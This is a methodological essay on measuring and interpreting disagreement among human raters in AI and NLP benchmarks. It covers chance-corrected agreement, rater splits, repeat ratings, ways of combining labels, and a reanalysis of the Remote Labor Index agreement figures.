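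### Testing a split by shuffling

Ordinary significance tests assume independent observations, and pairs of raters aren't independent because each rater belongs to several pairs. Prabhakaran and colleagues get round this by shuffling. They leave the ratings alone, reassign the group memberships to raters at random, and recalculate the figure of interest. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffled results more extreme than the real one. (Resampling the raters themselves doesn't work, as Artstein points out, because it would sometimes compare a rater with herself.)

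The test has almost no power with a small team. Five raters can split into a three and a two in only ten ways. The real split in the example has the largest gap of the ten, so its p-value is 0.10, the smallest possible when five raters are divided this way. A team needs at least seven raters, split three and four or two and five, before the p-value can fall below 0.05.

A worse problem arises if the groups came from clustering the same labels. Clustering already picks the split with the largest gap, or close to it, so the test will favor that split even if the raters differ only by chance. For five independent raters with about 88% agreement on 100 items, the best of the ten splits would typically show a gap of two or three percentage points between same-group and mixed pairs. Clusters found and tested on the same few raters therefore prove little unless the gap is far larger than that, as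 it is in the example.

The groups should come from information other than the ratings used to test them. They could be based on facts about the raters that the project recorded before rating began, or on clusters found on half of the items and tested on the other half. The clusters could also be found on one question and tested on another. If a split holds up on new items, these particular raters differ consistently. Finding out whether other raters would divide the same way requires more raters.

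### Repeat ratings

A rater who looks strict in one session may just have been inconsistent. Researchers can check how stable raters' labels are by having them label the same items again after enough time to forget their first answers.

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had 16 crowdworkers label 200 English texts twice, two weeks apart. The texts covered four tasks, with 50 texts each, and earlier raters had disagreed on all of them. On average, the crowdworkers matched their own earlier label 74.2% of the time and another rater's label 66.7% of the time.

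The two figures are most useful together. Suppose that each time they see a yes/no item, one rater says yes with probability p and another with probability q. Then

disagreement between them = their average disagreement with themselves + (p − q)²

If two raters had the same probabilities, they would disagree with each other as often as with themselves. Only the excess disagreement reflects a lasting difference between them. (With more than two labels, the excess is half the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities.) The crowdworkers disagreed with each other 33.3% of the time and with themselves 25.8% of the time, so more than three-quarters of their disagreement would have occurred even if they all had identical standards. The true share may be higher, since anyone who remembered a first answer would look more consistent than they were.

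The excess was 14 percentage points for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers often treat as an objective task, but only 6 for spotting offensive language.

Abercrombie and colleagues also propose a way to interpret single items. If raters are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other, the item is probably subjective, and if they are also inconsistent with themselves, it is probably ambiguous or difficult. Their experiment did not confirm this. Two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and the classes had no clear relation to agreement within or between raters (p = 0.26). The test was weak because the two researchers often disagreed, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47. Repeat ratings can be used to separate noise from lasting differences between raters, but there is not yet good evidence that they can be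 used to explain what those differences are about.

Few projects ask raters to rate the same items more than once. Abercrombie and colleagues searched a repository of more than 80,000 language-processing papers and found 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves.

### Five law students and 297 insurance clauses

The FrJUDGE dataset shows how much a reader can learn from published figures without the individual labels. In *JUDGEBERT*, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite 297 passages from Quebec insurance forms in simpler French. Five law students then compared each rewrite with its original and judged whether it was easier to read, which of 18 legal categories it belonged to, and, on a scale from 1 to 10, how well it preserved the legal meaning.

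For the meaning score, raters first chose a bracket: accurate (7 to 10), imprecise (2 to 6) or off-track (1). They then subtracted a point from the top of the bracket for each legal error. Two raters who chose different brackets could therefore give very different scores even if they had noticed the same errors.

The charts of each rater's labels suggest two groups on this question. Raters A, B and C gave more 10s, and raters D and E gave more 1s. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that legal expertise may explain the difference, because it lets a rater infer context and case law that the rewriting model did not have.

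| | Simplicity (4 labels) | Legal category (18 labels) | Preserved meaning (10 scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 57.17% | 60.24% | 25.96% |
| Alpha | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Implied expected agreement | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The last row shows expected agreement, calculated from the other two figures on the assumption that both are nominal. All three results are possible for the number of labels, so they are consistent with that assumption.

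Alpha is much lower for simplicity than for legal category mainly because the raters put somewhere between 48% and 69% of their simplicity labels in one category. Raw agreement is nearly the same on both questions. If the raters had spread their simplicity labels as widely as their legal categories, the same raw agreement would have given an alpha of about 0.52, which would close roughly nine-tenths of the gap. Beauchemin and colleagues say that alpha is low for simplicity and meaning because raters D and E regularly disagree with the other three, but for simplicity this can't be the main reason for the gap.

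The charts don't fit the explanation well either. Beauchemin and colleagues name only rater E as unusual on simplicity, because E chose "easier to read" more often than the others. E was also unusual on legal category, where E put most passages in the first class on the list, but alpha was still 0.55.

A split could still be one reason that raw agreement on simplicity is only 57%. To estimate its largest plausible effect, suppose that pairs of raters from different groups agreed only 48% of the time, the rate for randomly paired labels. Six of the ten pairs are mixed in this way, so the four pairs within the supposed groups would have to average 71% to bring the overall figure to 57%. With expected agreement unchanged, their chance-corrected score would be about 0.45. If E were the only outlier and matched the others at the chance rate, the remaining four raters would score about 0.30. Even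 on these generous assumptions, raters who supposedly share a standard disagree a good deal.

The same calculation for preserved meaning gives 38% agreement within the groups and a score of about 0.25. The rater-group explanation is harder to rule out here, because raters with opposed standards can agree less often than chance. If mixed pairs gave the same rating to fewer than 10% of passages, same-group pairs could agree on more than half. Such low agreement between mixed pairs is conceivable if one group mostly gives 10s and the other mostly gives 1s.

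Calculating alpha for A, B and C alone on each question, along with the raw agreement of all ten pairs, would settle the matter. If the three raters' alpha for simplicity were around 0.5, Beauchemin and colleagues would be largely right about D and E. If it stayed near 0.2, the split would explain little of the low alpha. For preserved meaning, the calculation should use interval alpha, since nominal alpha treats an 8 and a 9 as a complete disagreement. Repeating it with the three brackets in place of the scores could show whether the raters differ in their choice of bracket or in the errors they count.

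None of this would show whether D and E would be just as strict if they repeated their ratings. Beauchemin and colleagues documented their evaluation on a standard form that includes a question about repeat ratings, but their answer gives only agreement between raters. They also classified the rating as objective, meaning that a repeat would always give the same score. With an alpha of 0.10, that is hard to accept without evidence from repeat ratings.

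### Team composition

Agreement can vary widely within a project because different people label different batches. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had raters check 1,482 tweets about Covid-19 and immigration for enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Each tweet was labelled implicit premise, implicit conclusion or none. Three of the five raters labelled each batch of about 185 tweets, and all five labelled one shared set. The last column below again comes from the formula for expected agreement.

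| Batch | Raters | Raw agreement | Alpha | Implied expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split A, set 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 91.0% | 0.753 | 0.64 |
| Split A, set 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 85.7% | 0.693 | 0.53 |
| Final, set 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 80.5% | 0.544 | 0.57 |
| Final, set 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 72.8% | 0.381 | 0.56 |
| Final, set 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 74.8% | 0.324 | 0.63 |
| Split B, set 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 56.8% | 0.280 | 0.40 |
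| Split B, set 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 51.9% | 0.218 | 0.38 |
| Shared set | All five | 63.7% | 0.367 | 0.43 |

Alpha ranges from 0.218 to 0.753 under the same guidelines. It is low in split B because the raters there disagreed much more often. Class imbalance doesn't explain the low alpha, since split B had the most evenly spread labels. Imbalance does explain why, in the final sets, set 2 has higher raw agreement than set 3 but a lower alpha.

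Pastor and Oostdijk attribute the range mainly to who was on the team. The three trios' alphas don't overlap, which supports this explanation, but the batches also contained different tweets. The shared set is better evidence because everyone labelled the same 186 tweets. Raters 1, 2 and 3 formed a cluster there too, with pairwise kappas of up to 0.803, while raters 4 and 5 agreed less with the rest. The cluster therefore appears in two separate sets of tweets. This is close to the held-out test described above, but with only five raters.

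Alpha can also vary between batches rated by the same team. Raters 2, 3 and 4 had an alpha of 0.544 on one batch and 0.324 on another. The tweets in the batch with the lower alpha may have been harder, or the raters may have been more tired. They reported that the quality of their work dropped noticeably after two hours in a day.

### Different instructions

In *Exposía*, the two grades for each draft came from different groups of instructors. Group 1 graded during the semester, when students' marks were at stake, and had instructions to resolve any doubt in the student's favour. Group 2 graded the same drafts after the course ended, without that instruction.

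Group 1 gave higher average scores on 29 of the 36 criteria and lower scores on four. The average difference was 0.16 points per criterion, which adds up to almost six points per draft. The difference was largest for the relevance of the literature cited, where Group 1 scored 0.64 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2. Alpha for that criterion was 0.03, but the correlation between the two groups' scores was 0.35. A correlation well above alpha is a sign that one group scores higher than the other, because a constant difference between groups lowers alpha but doesn't affect the correlation.

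The groups differed in seniority as well as in their instructions. Student helpers gave 43 of the 55 grades in Group 1, and PhD researchers and other senior staff gave 47 of the 55 in Group 2. Senior staff may grade more strictly whatever the instruction. Separating the two causes would have required some senior and some junior instructors under each instruction.

The instructors also graded the reviews that students wrote of each other's drafts. For 60 of these reviews, two instructors from Group 2 each gave scores, and their alpha, averaged over the criteria, was 0.13. The average alpha between the two groups on the full set of 110 reviews was also 0.13, and the average difference in scores between the groups was only 0.02 points. Neither the instruction nor seniority therefore explains the low alpha for reviews.

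### Demographic background

Projects often record raters' age, gender and ethnicity, so they can group raters without using the labels. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested such groups on DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations in which people tried to draw unsafe replies from a chatbot. The 104 raters, all living in the United States, each judged every conversation for 16 kinds of safety problem. The analysis treated a rater as having judged a conversation unsafe if they flagged any of the 16.

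Neither age nor gender made a significant difference on its own. Some combinations of ethnicity and gender did.

| Group | Alpha within the group | Agreement with other raters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine raters | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men agreed with each other more than with outsiders, partly because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Only their ratio of in-group agreement to agreement with outsiders stayed significant after a correction for the number of tests, and the group had just nine members. Asian women agreed with outsiders more than with each other, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a group with a shared view of safety.

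The alphas within groups matter more than the ratios for explaining a low overall alpha. No group, including the combined ones, had an internal alpha above 0.24, so most of the disagreement remains after dividing the raters by background. Prabhakaran and colleagues suspect that alpha overcorrects for class imbalance here, but safe ratings outnumbered unsafe ones only by about two to one. Ignoring the "unsure" ratings, an alpha of 0.17 at that ratio means that raters agreed about 63% of the time. With evenly split labels and the same amount of disagreement, alpha would still have been only about 0.26.

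Region had a more consistent effect in their other dataset, in which 4,309 people from eight parts of the world judged how offensive 4,554 social media comments were. In six regions, raters agreed with each other significantly more than with people from other regions, but the differences were small and alpha was low in both cases. Among North Americans, for example, alpha was 0.143, compared with 0.110 between them and everyone else.

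The later studies, *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) and *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), don't show that raters' background explains much more. A project that finds no demographic split may still have strict and lenient raters, since people of the same age, gender and ethnicity can read the same guidelines differently. The agreement matrix would show a split between strict and lenient raters that a comparison of demographic groups would miss.

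## Deciding what to do with the labels when raters split

A majority vote removes many scattered mistakes from an answer key. But if the raters apply different standards, the key will reflect whichever standard has more supporters on the panel.

### What a split does to the answer key

Suppose one chatbot wrote all 100 responses in the five-rater example. The three lenient raters outvote the two strict ones, so the majority label is "unsafe" for four responses and the chatbot's measured safety rate is 96%. If a strict rater replaces a lenient one, the majority label is "unsafe" for 24 responses and the rate falls to 76%.

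The lenient raters consider 96% of the responses safe and the strict raters 76%, so averaging the labels produces a figure in between that matches neither group's view. The average also depends on how many strict raters there are. With two, 12% of all ratings are "unsafe", which makes the chatbot 88% safe. With three, it is 84% safe.

The choice can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second chatbot writes 10 responses that every rater marks unsafe and 90 that every rater marks safe.

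| How the labels are combined | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label, two strict raters out of five | 96% safe | 90% safe |
| Majority label, three strict raters out of five | 76% safe | 90% safe |
| Average, two strict raters out of five | 88% safe | 90% safe |
| Average, three strict raters out of five | 84% safe | 90% safe |

Many projects draw different raters for each item, so the key depends partly on chance. If 60% of a large pool is lenient and three random raters label each response, a disputed response gets a majority of strict raters 35% of the time. The key would then list about seven of the 20 disputed responses as unsafe, and repeating the labeling with newly drawn raters would change the label of about nine of them. With 25 raters per response, strict raters would still be the majority 15% of the time. Adding raters makes the key more stable only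 by moving the disputed labels toward the larger group's standard.

### What a split does to a trained model

Using the same raters' labels to train and test a model creates a further problem. The model can learn the raters' habits along with the task, and both then raise its test score. Reidsma and Carletta could measure this effect in their simulation because they knew the true labels.

Each of their items had one feature with five possible values, and one of five labels. No label was rare, since each applied to between 17% and 25% of the items. They tested eight levels of how well the feature predicted the label, and created 200 corrupted sets of labels with kappas from 0 to 1. The simulated rater either made mistakes at random or overused the least common label. To calculate kappa, they simulated a second rater who made the same kind and number of mistakes.

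When the labeling mistakes were random, the neural network's accuracy rose with kappa, starting at 20% for a kappa of 0, which is no better than guessing. It scored higher against the true labels than against the test labels because it couldn't predict random mistakes, so it often gave the right answer where the test label was wrong.

An overused label could inflate the network's score because the network learned to overuse it too. When the feature predicted the label very well, the inflation appeared only below a kappa of about 0.55, but when the relationship between feature and label was moderate or strong, it appeared even at kappas that researchers usually accept. Using alpha instead of kappa, or changing the amount of data, made little difference.

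The simulation didn't include a rare category, but the same thing can happen with one. In the five-rater example, a classifier trained and tested on the strict raters' labels could score 100%, but only four of its 24 "unsafe" answers would match the lenient raters' labels.

With real data, researchers can look for this problem by testing a model on examples from annotators whose work was not in its training data. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) did this for three language-understanding datasets. Accuracy fell by up to 23 percentage points on one, OpenBookQA. On the other two, it fell in roughly half of the tests, by up to ten points on one dataset and five on the other. Crowdworkers wrote the examples in these datasets, so the models may have learned the workers' writing habits as well as their standards.

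Newer studies confirm that patterned errors do more harm than random ones, although they measure the harm differently. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a small model to make decisions such as which department should handle a support ticket. Its accuracy was 86.9% with the original training labels. Replacing 20% of those labels at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while replacing the same share with the option most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. Because the test labels stayed clean, the experiment can't show whether patterned errors also inflate a model's score. Khan and Misri ran each condition only once, on synthetic text, and they used the test items to choose the confusable options, which may exaggerate the gap.

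Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug had a true effect of 1.0 on the log-odds of a side effect. Labels with 15% random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other simulated annotators were about 94% accurate, but one mostly missed side effects in treated patients and the other mostly missed them in untreated patients. Their labels gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43, respectively. A benchmark that compares two chatbots can be biased in the same way if strict raters label more of one chatbot's responses.

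Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns in the items on which two raters disagree, by testing whether one rater's label predicts the other's. The test has to allow for the fact that, on these items, the two raters can never have chosen the same label. It is useless for yes/no labels, because raters who disagree always give opposite answers. For those labels, the direction of the disagreements is more informative. In the example, a lenient and a strict rater disagree 20 times, and the strict rater says "unsafe" every time. If both directions were equally likely, the chance of all 20 disagreements going the same way would be about one in 500,000.

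### Is the disagreement an error?

Content analysts have traditionally treated all disagreement as error. On this view, each item has one correct label, and raters miss it because of random slips or coder bias (a rater's own consistent way of reading the instructions). The usual remedy is to narrow the instructions until raters agree, or to drop the question. This approach suits a benchmark that tests whether a system follows a written policy, since the policy is supposed to give the same answer whoever applies it.

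Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, argue that some texts have more than one correct label. A text may contain too little information to settle which label applies, or it may have several meanings at once. Sometimes the categories allow raters to record the same meaning in two ways. For example, the American politician Stacey Abrams tweeted in 2020 that Donald Trump "will likely not win", which raters could code as a likely defeat or as an unlikely win.

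Forcing raters to agree on such texts with a tie-breaking rule makes the coding of Abrams's tweet consistent, but a tweet with the same meaning and slightly different wording may then get a different code. Restricting a category to explicit cases can also remove most of what researchers want to study. In one project on conspiracy theories in news comments, only a tiny fraction of posts referred unambiguously to a conspiracy theory.

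Baden and colleagues propose separating valid disagreement, which comes from the text and so recurs on the same texts whoever rates them, from coder bias, where a rater differs from the others in the same way on many texts. The five-rater example fits both descriptions, because the same 20 responses always divide the panel and the same two raters always take the strict side. A difference in thresholds would produce this pattern, since it only affects borderline items. The proposal helps to separate ambiguous texts from careless or idiosyncratic raters, but it doesn't show whether the strict raters are wrong.

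No calculation on the labels alone could show that. The strict raters may be marking 20 responses too many, or the lenient raters 20 too few. A similar limit applies in *BA-DPO* (2026), which presents a method for removing raters' biases from the preference data used to train language models. The data determine the biases only up to a common offset, so someone has to decide what counts as bias. The paper treats that decision as a value judgment that should involve the people affected.

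### Asking raters to justify their labels

Researchers can often settle a split by consulting the written instructions. They can ask members of each group which rule supports the labels they gave to the disputed items, then ask people who don't know who gave which label whether the rule does support it.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *VariErr NLI*. Four raters judged whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. The team chose these pairs because earlier raters had disagreed about them. At least a month later, the same four raters judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

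In one pair, newspaper inserts might cost as little as five or six cents according to the first sentence, and can cost as much as $5 according to the second. One rater said the second sentence followed from the first, but all four raters, including that one, later rejected that rater's explanation. Another rater saw a contradiction and later took it back, although two colleagues found the explanation reasonable. The other two raters said the first sentence doesn't give a maximum price, and everyone accepted their explanations.

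By this definition, 129 of the 878 different labels given to the items were errors. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed labels whose explanations the raters who wrote them had rejected, and to 0.69 when they kept only labels that at least two of the other three raters accepted. The last figure is weak evidence of quality, because removing labels that other raters reject tends to raise agreement automatically. A more informative result is that items still had 1.5 different labels on average after raters reviewed their own work, compared with 1.76 before, so much of the disagreement did not come from mistakes that the raters themselves would correct.

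These raters judged whether an explanation made sense, but a benchmark based on a policy needs a stricter question, because a rater can call a response unsafe for a sensible reason that the policy doesn't cover. It also helps to collect explanations during labelling, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyses their data, notes that explanations given afterwards may be rationalisations.

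The answers point to different remedies:

| Who can justify their labels from the instructions? | What to do |
|---|---|
| Only one group | Retrain the other group and have it relabel the items |
| Neither group | Add a rule for these items and relabel them |
| Both groups, but the benchmark needs a single standard | Choose one reading, rewrite the rule and relabel |
| Both groups, and the benchmark is meant to reflect different views | Publish labels for each group, or keep the full distribution |

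In *Exposía*, the instructor who misunderstood the check for metadata would have failed this test. The instructors who were told to resolve doubts in the student's favour would have passed, as would their stricter colleagues, who were not told to do so. If raters are only told to use their own judgment, the instructions justify almost any label, and the project has in effect chosen the last row.

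### Clarifying the instructions

The best evidence for rewriting instructions comes from one of the 14 political science tasks that Nakamura and colleagues labelled. The task, from a study by Schub, was to decide whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Their first instructions followed a standard template, and the revised ones had clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When the same three people relabelled the same texts, alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. If the mix of labels stayed roughly the same, the share of rater pairs that disagreed fell from 36% to about 18%.

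The rise may overstate how much the new instructions would help other people, because the raters were also the researchers and had already seen these 100 texts. A fairer test would give the old and new instructions to separate groups of new raters, with texts that nobody used when revising the instructions. Language models provide some independent support, since several reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with the human raters under the new instructions. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

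Researchers can find the unclear cases without having several people read every text. Nakamura and colleagues ran 13 language models on the same texts and suggest that people review the texts on which the models disagree. In the tasks where human agreement was relatively high, two randomly chosen models disagreed about 25% of the time on texts on which the human raters had disagreed, and about 8% on the others.

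Another solution is to merge categories that raters can't tell apart. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, had three professional dictionary editors review the hard cases in a benchmark for identifying which sense of a word is used in a sentence. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.537 with the finest distinctions between senses. Merging similar senses raised both the editors' agreement and the models' accuracy with all four lists of senses the researchers used. Merging is reasonable if the lost distinctions don't matter to the benchmark's users. It can't help with a yes/no label, because merging the two categories would leave only one.

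New instructions may also change what the benchmark measures. Counting every unclear response as safe would make the five raters agree by adopting the lenient standard. That is fine if the benchmark's makers intend it and say so.

### Retraining or removing raters

Retraining is the right choice when one group can't justify its labels and the instructions are already clear. Removing raters makes sense if they still can't apply the rules after retraining, or if they never read the items. A rise in alpha doesn't show that the right raters were removed. In the five-rater example, alpha rises to 1 whichever group is removed.

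Software that estimates raters' competence can make the same mistake. The usual methods assume that each item has one correct label, so someone who often departs from the consensus looks incompetent. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposes a method that assumes one correct label per group. The method estimates how often each rater departs from their own group's label and treats only those departures as noise.

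The test of *NUTMEG* used 150 simulated raters, 80% in one group and 20% in another, with five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, the standard methods recovered the smaller group's labels less accurately, while *NUTMEG* recovered most of them. Its estimates of rater competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the most similar older method.

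The simulated raters fit *NUTMEG*'s assumptions exactly, so real data would probably be harder. The method also requires each rater's group as input, and it overestimates how often groups disagree when disagreement is rare. This overestimate matters for a rare category, where the groups may agree on most items because most items are clear.

Similarly, choosing raters by how well they match a reference may not make the results less biased. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that using labels from language models with higher F1 scores against human labels did not lead to less biased results.

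### Publishing separate labels for each group

If both groups can justify their labels and neither standard is clearly the right one for the benchmark, publishing two keys is more honest than publishing one. The first chatbot would then be 96% safe by the lenient standard and 76% safe by the strict one, while the second would be 90% safe by both. Readers could see that the ranking depends on the standard and choose the standard that suits their product.

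Each key needs enough raters. If only one strict rater labels each item, you can't tell that rater's standard from their mistakes, and with two, a single mistake produces a tie. Each group also needs a description that readers can apply, such as "counts medical advice without a warning as unsafe", rather than a label like "Cluster 2".

Researchers who can't assign raters to groups can still publish a range. Nakamura and colleagues recommend marking every item for which a different label would be defensible, then calculating the result twice, once with all the marked items labelled "no" and once with them all labelled "yes". For the first chatbot, this gives a range of 4% to 24% unsafe responses. The range will be too narrow if reviewers overlook ambiguous items.

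A study can publish one set of official labels and still preserve the raters' disagreement. Philippov and colleagues use a two-out-of-three vote for their benchmark's official labels, but they also release each editor's choice and the reasons for it, so anyone who disagrees with the vote can score models another way.

### Scoring against the distribution of labels

A benchmark can record the share of raters who gave each label, instead of choosing one label, and score a model on how closely it predicts those shares. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares, so a perfect score is 0. If two of five raters call a response unsafe and the model predicts 90%, the squared difference for that response is (0.9 − 0.4)², or 0.25.

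Using the share of raters who chose a label suits questions on which people legitimately differ, provided the raters represent the population of interest. It works poorly when raters apply two conflicting standards. In the example, each disputed response would have an "unsafe" share of 40% even though no rater was in doubt, and scattered mistakes would produce the same share. Replacing one lenient rater with a strict one would raise it to 60%.

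Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, used alpha to decide whether to score models against the majority answer or the distribution of answers. They tested six models that can process video on 300 deleted TikTok posts, using five yes/no questions that people had already answered about each post. For questions with an alpha of at least 0.667, they took the majority vote as the correct answer and measured precision, recall and F1. For the rest, they used the Brier score and a similar measure of the distance between distributions. Larger models tended to do well on the first set, but on the second a medium-sized model, Gemma 3 12B, matched or beat the 27B version on five of six measures.

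A fixed alpha threshold could treat a question differently just because one answer is rare. *PoliTok-DE* (Ruiz, Nanz and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports how often people gave each answer, so we can check whether this happens. The last two columns below come from the base-rate formula.

| Question about the post | Rarer answer | Alpha | Rater pairs that disagreed | Alpha if yes and no were equally common |
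|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it political? | 14% | 0.81 | 5% | 0.91 |
| Is it about Saxony? | 19% | 0.74 | 8% | 0.84 |
| Is it fun? | 37% | 0.55 | 21% | 0.58 |
| Is it intolerant? | 21% | 0.48 | 17% | 0.66 |
| Is it thought-provoking? | 37% | 0.38 | 29% | 0.42 |

The threshold works reasonably well here. The two questions with the rarest answers both pass, because raters seldom disagreed about them. The question about intolerance has a lower alpha than the one about fun, even though raters disagreed about it less often. But it would have narrowly missed the threshold even if its answers had been evenly split.

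In Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, raw agreement was 88% on fiscal policy and 89% on Western dysfunction. Under the alpha threshold, only fiscal policy would go to a majority vote, because a rare label lowered alpha for Western dysfunction to 0.392. The threshold is right to rule out a majority vote there, since raters matched each other's rare labels less than half the time. But the Brier score is a bad substitute, because a system that always predicted the common label with certainty would score about 0.07, which looks excellent, without ever finding a rare case.

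The TikTok results should also be compared with a constant prediction. Predicting a 20.5% chance of intolerance for every post would give a Brier score of roughly 0.11 to 0.13, depending on how many people rated each post. The six models scored between 0.12 and 0.37. On the two questions about entertainment, a constant prediction of this kind would have scored better than all six. The medium-sized model's advantage on these questions is therefore not good evidence that it can identify what divides people.

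Related research suggests that disagreement is generally hard to predict. *STABLEVAL* (2026) cites studies in which language models often failed to reproduce human patterns of disagreement, especially on tasks involving emotions or context. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports that models that predict individual raters make larger errors for raters who disagree more with the others, the same people a majority vote ignores. Having less data on a rater made no significant difference.

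The threshold can also miss a consistent split between raters. In the five-rater example, alpha is 0.75 with four strict raters and one lenient one, so the question would go to a majority vote despite a consistent difference on 20 responses. The reason for the disagreement is therefore a better guide to scoring than alpha alone. If a project uses the Brier score for a question with a rare answer, it should also calculate the score on only the items where at least one rater gave that answer. In the task on Western dysfunction, the score of the system that always predicts the common label would then worsen from 0.07 to at least 0.30.

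## Judging a published benchmark from its summary figures

Few benchmark papers publish individual ratings, so most readers can't calculate alpha themselves. But they can often narrow the range of possible alphas using an agreement figure and the share of items that received each label. They can also use these figures to check whether class imbalance explains a low alpha.

### The Remote Labor Index

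*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents can do paid freelance work. It uses 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design, each with a brief and the work that a professional delivered. Six agents worked from the same briefs. Three raters compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

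Mazeika and colleagues report success rates from 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2.5% for Manus, or two to six projects out of 240. They also report 94.4% agreement between raters and call this high reliability, but they don't give a chance-corrected score.

### Bounds on alpha

Raw agreement of 94.4% on a yes/no question is compatible with any alpha from about −0.03 to 0.89, depending on how often raters say yes. The published success rates narrow this range. The calculation below, which is not from the paper, assumes that three raters judged every piece of work, that 94.4% is the share of rater pairs who agreed on whether to accept it, and that the average success rate was 1.75%, roughly the mean of the six published rates.

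When three raters split on an item, two of their three pairs disagree. If 5.6% of all pairs disagreed, the raters split on 5.6% × 3/2 = 8.4% of items. The base rate of "accept" then depends on how many of the successes, the 1.75% of items that a majority accepted, were unanimous. If all of them were, only one rater accepted each split item, and the base rate was 1.75% + 8.4%/3 = 4.55%. If none were, 1.75% of items had two votes to accept and another 6.65% had one, so the base rate was (2 × 1.75% + 6.65%)/3 = 3.38%.

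| | All successes unanimous | No successes unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of "accept" | 4.55% | 3.38% |
| Expected disagreement | 8.7% | 6.5% |
| Alpha | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Positive agreement | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Alpha is therefore between about 0.14 and 0.36. When one rater accepted a piece of work, another would have accepted it 17% to 38% of the time. Someone who rejected every piece without reading it would have matched a typical rater at least 95% of the time, more often than the raters matched each other.

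The range changes if "agreement" is defined differently. A figure caption in the paper mentions two to three evaluations per project, so a third rater may have judged only the work on which the first two disagreed. Scale AI's leaderboard for the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, links the 94.4% to a majority vote, so the figure could be the share of ratings that matched the majority.

| Possible meaning of 94.4% | Alpha |
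|---|---|
| Rater pairs that agreed | 0.14 to 0.36 |
| Work on which all three raters agreed | 0.22 to 0.46 |
| Ratings that matched the majority verdict | 0.03 to 0.18 |
| Work on which the first two raters agreed, with a third only for ties | −0.03 to 0.36 |

The raters' own success rates may also have been higher than the published ones, because the researchers audited every success before publication. If the majority had accepted 3% of the work before the audit, the first range would be 0.23 to 0.49. Finally, the agreement figure comes from a random subset of projects, where successes may have been more or less common than in the full set. If the subset was typical, alpha was below 0.5 under all of these assumptions.

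Before finalizing the instructions, Mazeika and colleagues revised them and checked the raters' work until agreement reached at least 85%. Because there were so few successes, 85% agreement would have meant an alpha between about −0.01 and 0.11. Raters could have met that target while agreeing hardly more than chance on what to accept.

### What supports the low success rates

The paper's main finding is that agents failed almost every project, and raters agreed well about failures, with negative agreement of about 97%. Many of the faults were obvious, since 36% of the agents' work was incomplete and 18% contained corrupted files. The audit also protects the success rates against overly lenient raters.

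Two of the researchers looked for the opposite mistake, work that the raters had wrongly rejected, by judging one agent's work on each of 50 randomly chosen projects. They found none, so the rate of wrong rejections is at most 5.8% with 95% confidence. This is good evidence that agents failed most projects but weak support for the exact success rates, because 5.8% is more than twice the best agent's success rate. To lower the limit to 1%, the researchers would have needed to check about 300 pieces of work without finding a mistake.

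The ranking of the agents is less certain. Under the first reading of the 94.4%, each agent had on average 16 to 20 projects that exactly one of the three raters wanted to accept, but the best agent had only four more successes than the worst.

### An old agreement figure beside new scores

Success rates have since risen a great deal. In July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The first published score was 16.1%, but *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, notes that it covered only 218 of the 240 projects. In November 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page about a newer model, gave a score of 41.3%.

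If raters still agreed 94.4% of the time, alpha would now be much higher:

| Success rate | Alpha at 94.4% agreement |
|---|---|
| 1.75% (average, October 2025) | 0.14 to 0.36 |
| 15.8% (best, July 2026) | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| 41.3% (best, November 2026) | 0.88 to 0.89 |

None of these sources reports a new measurement of agreement. Scale AI's leaderboard lists the 94.4% agreement figure from 2025 beside the score of 15.8%. The Center for AI Safety's update and Anthropic's page give no agreement figure, though Anthropic's page refers readers to a separate document for its methods. The alpha of 0.88 is therefore only inferred from the 2025 figure.

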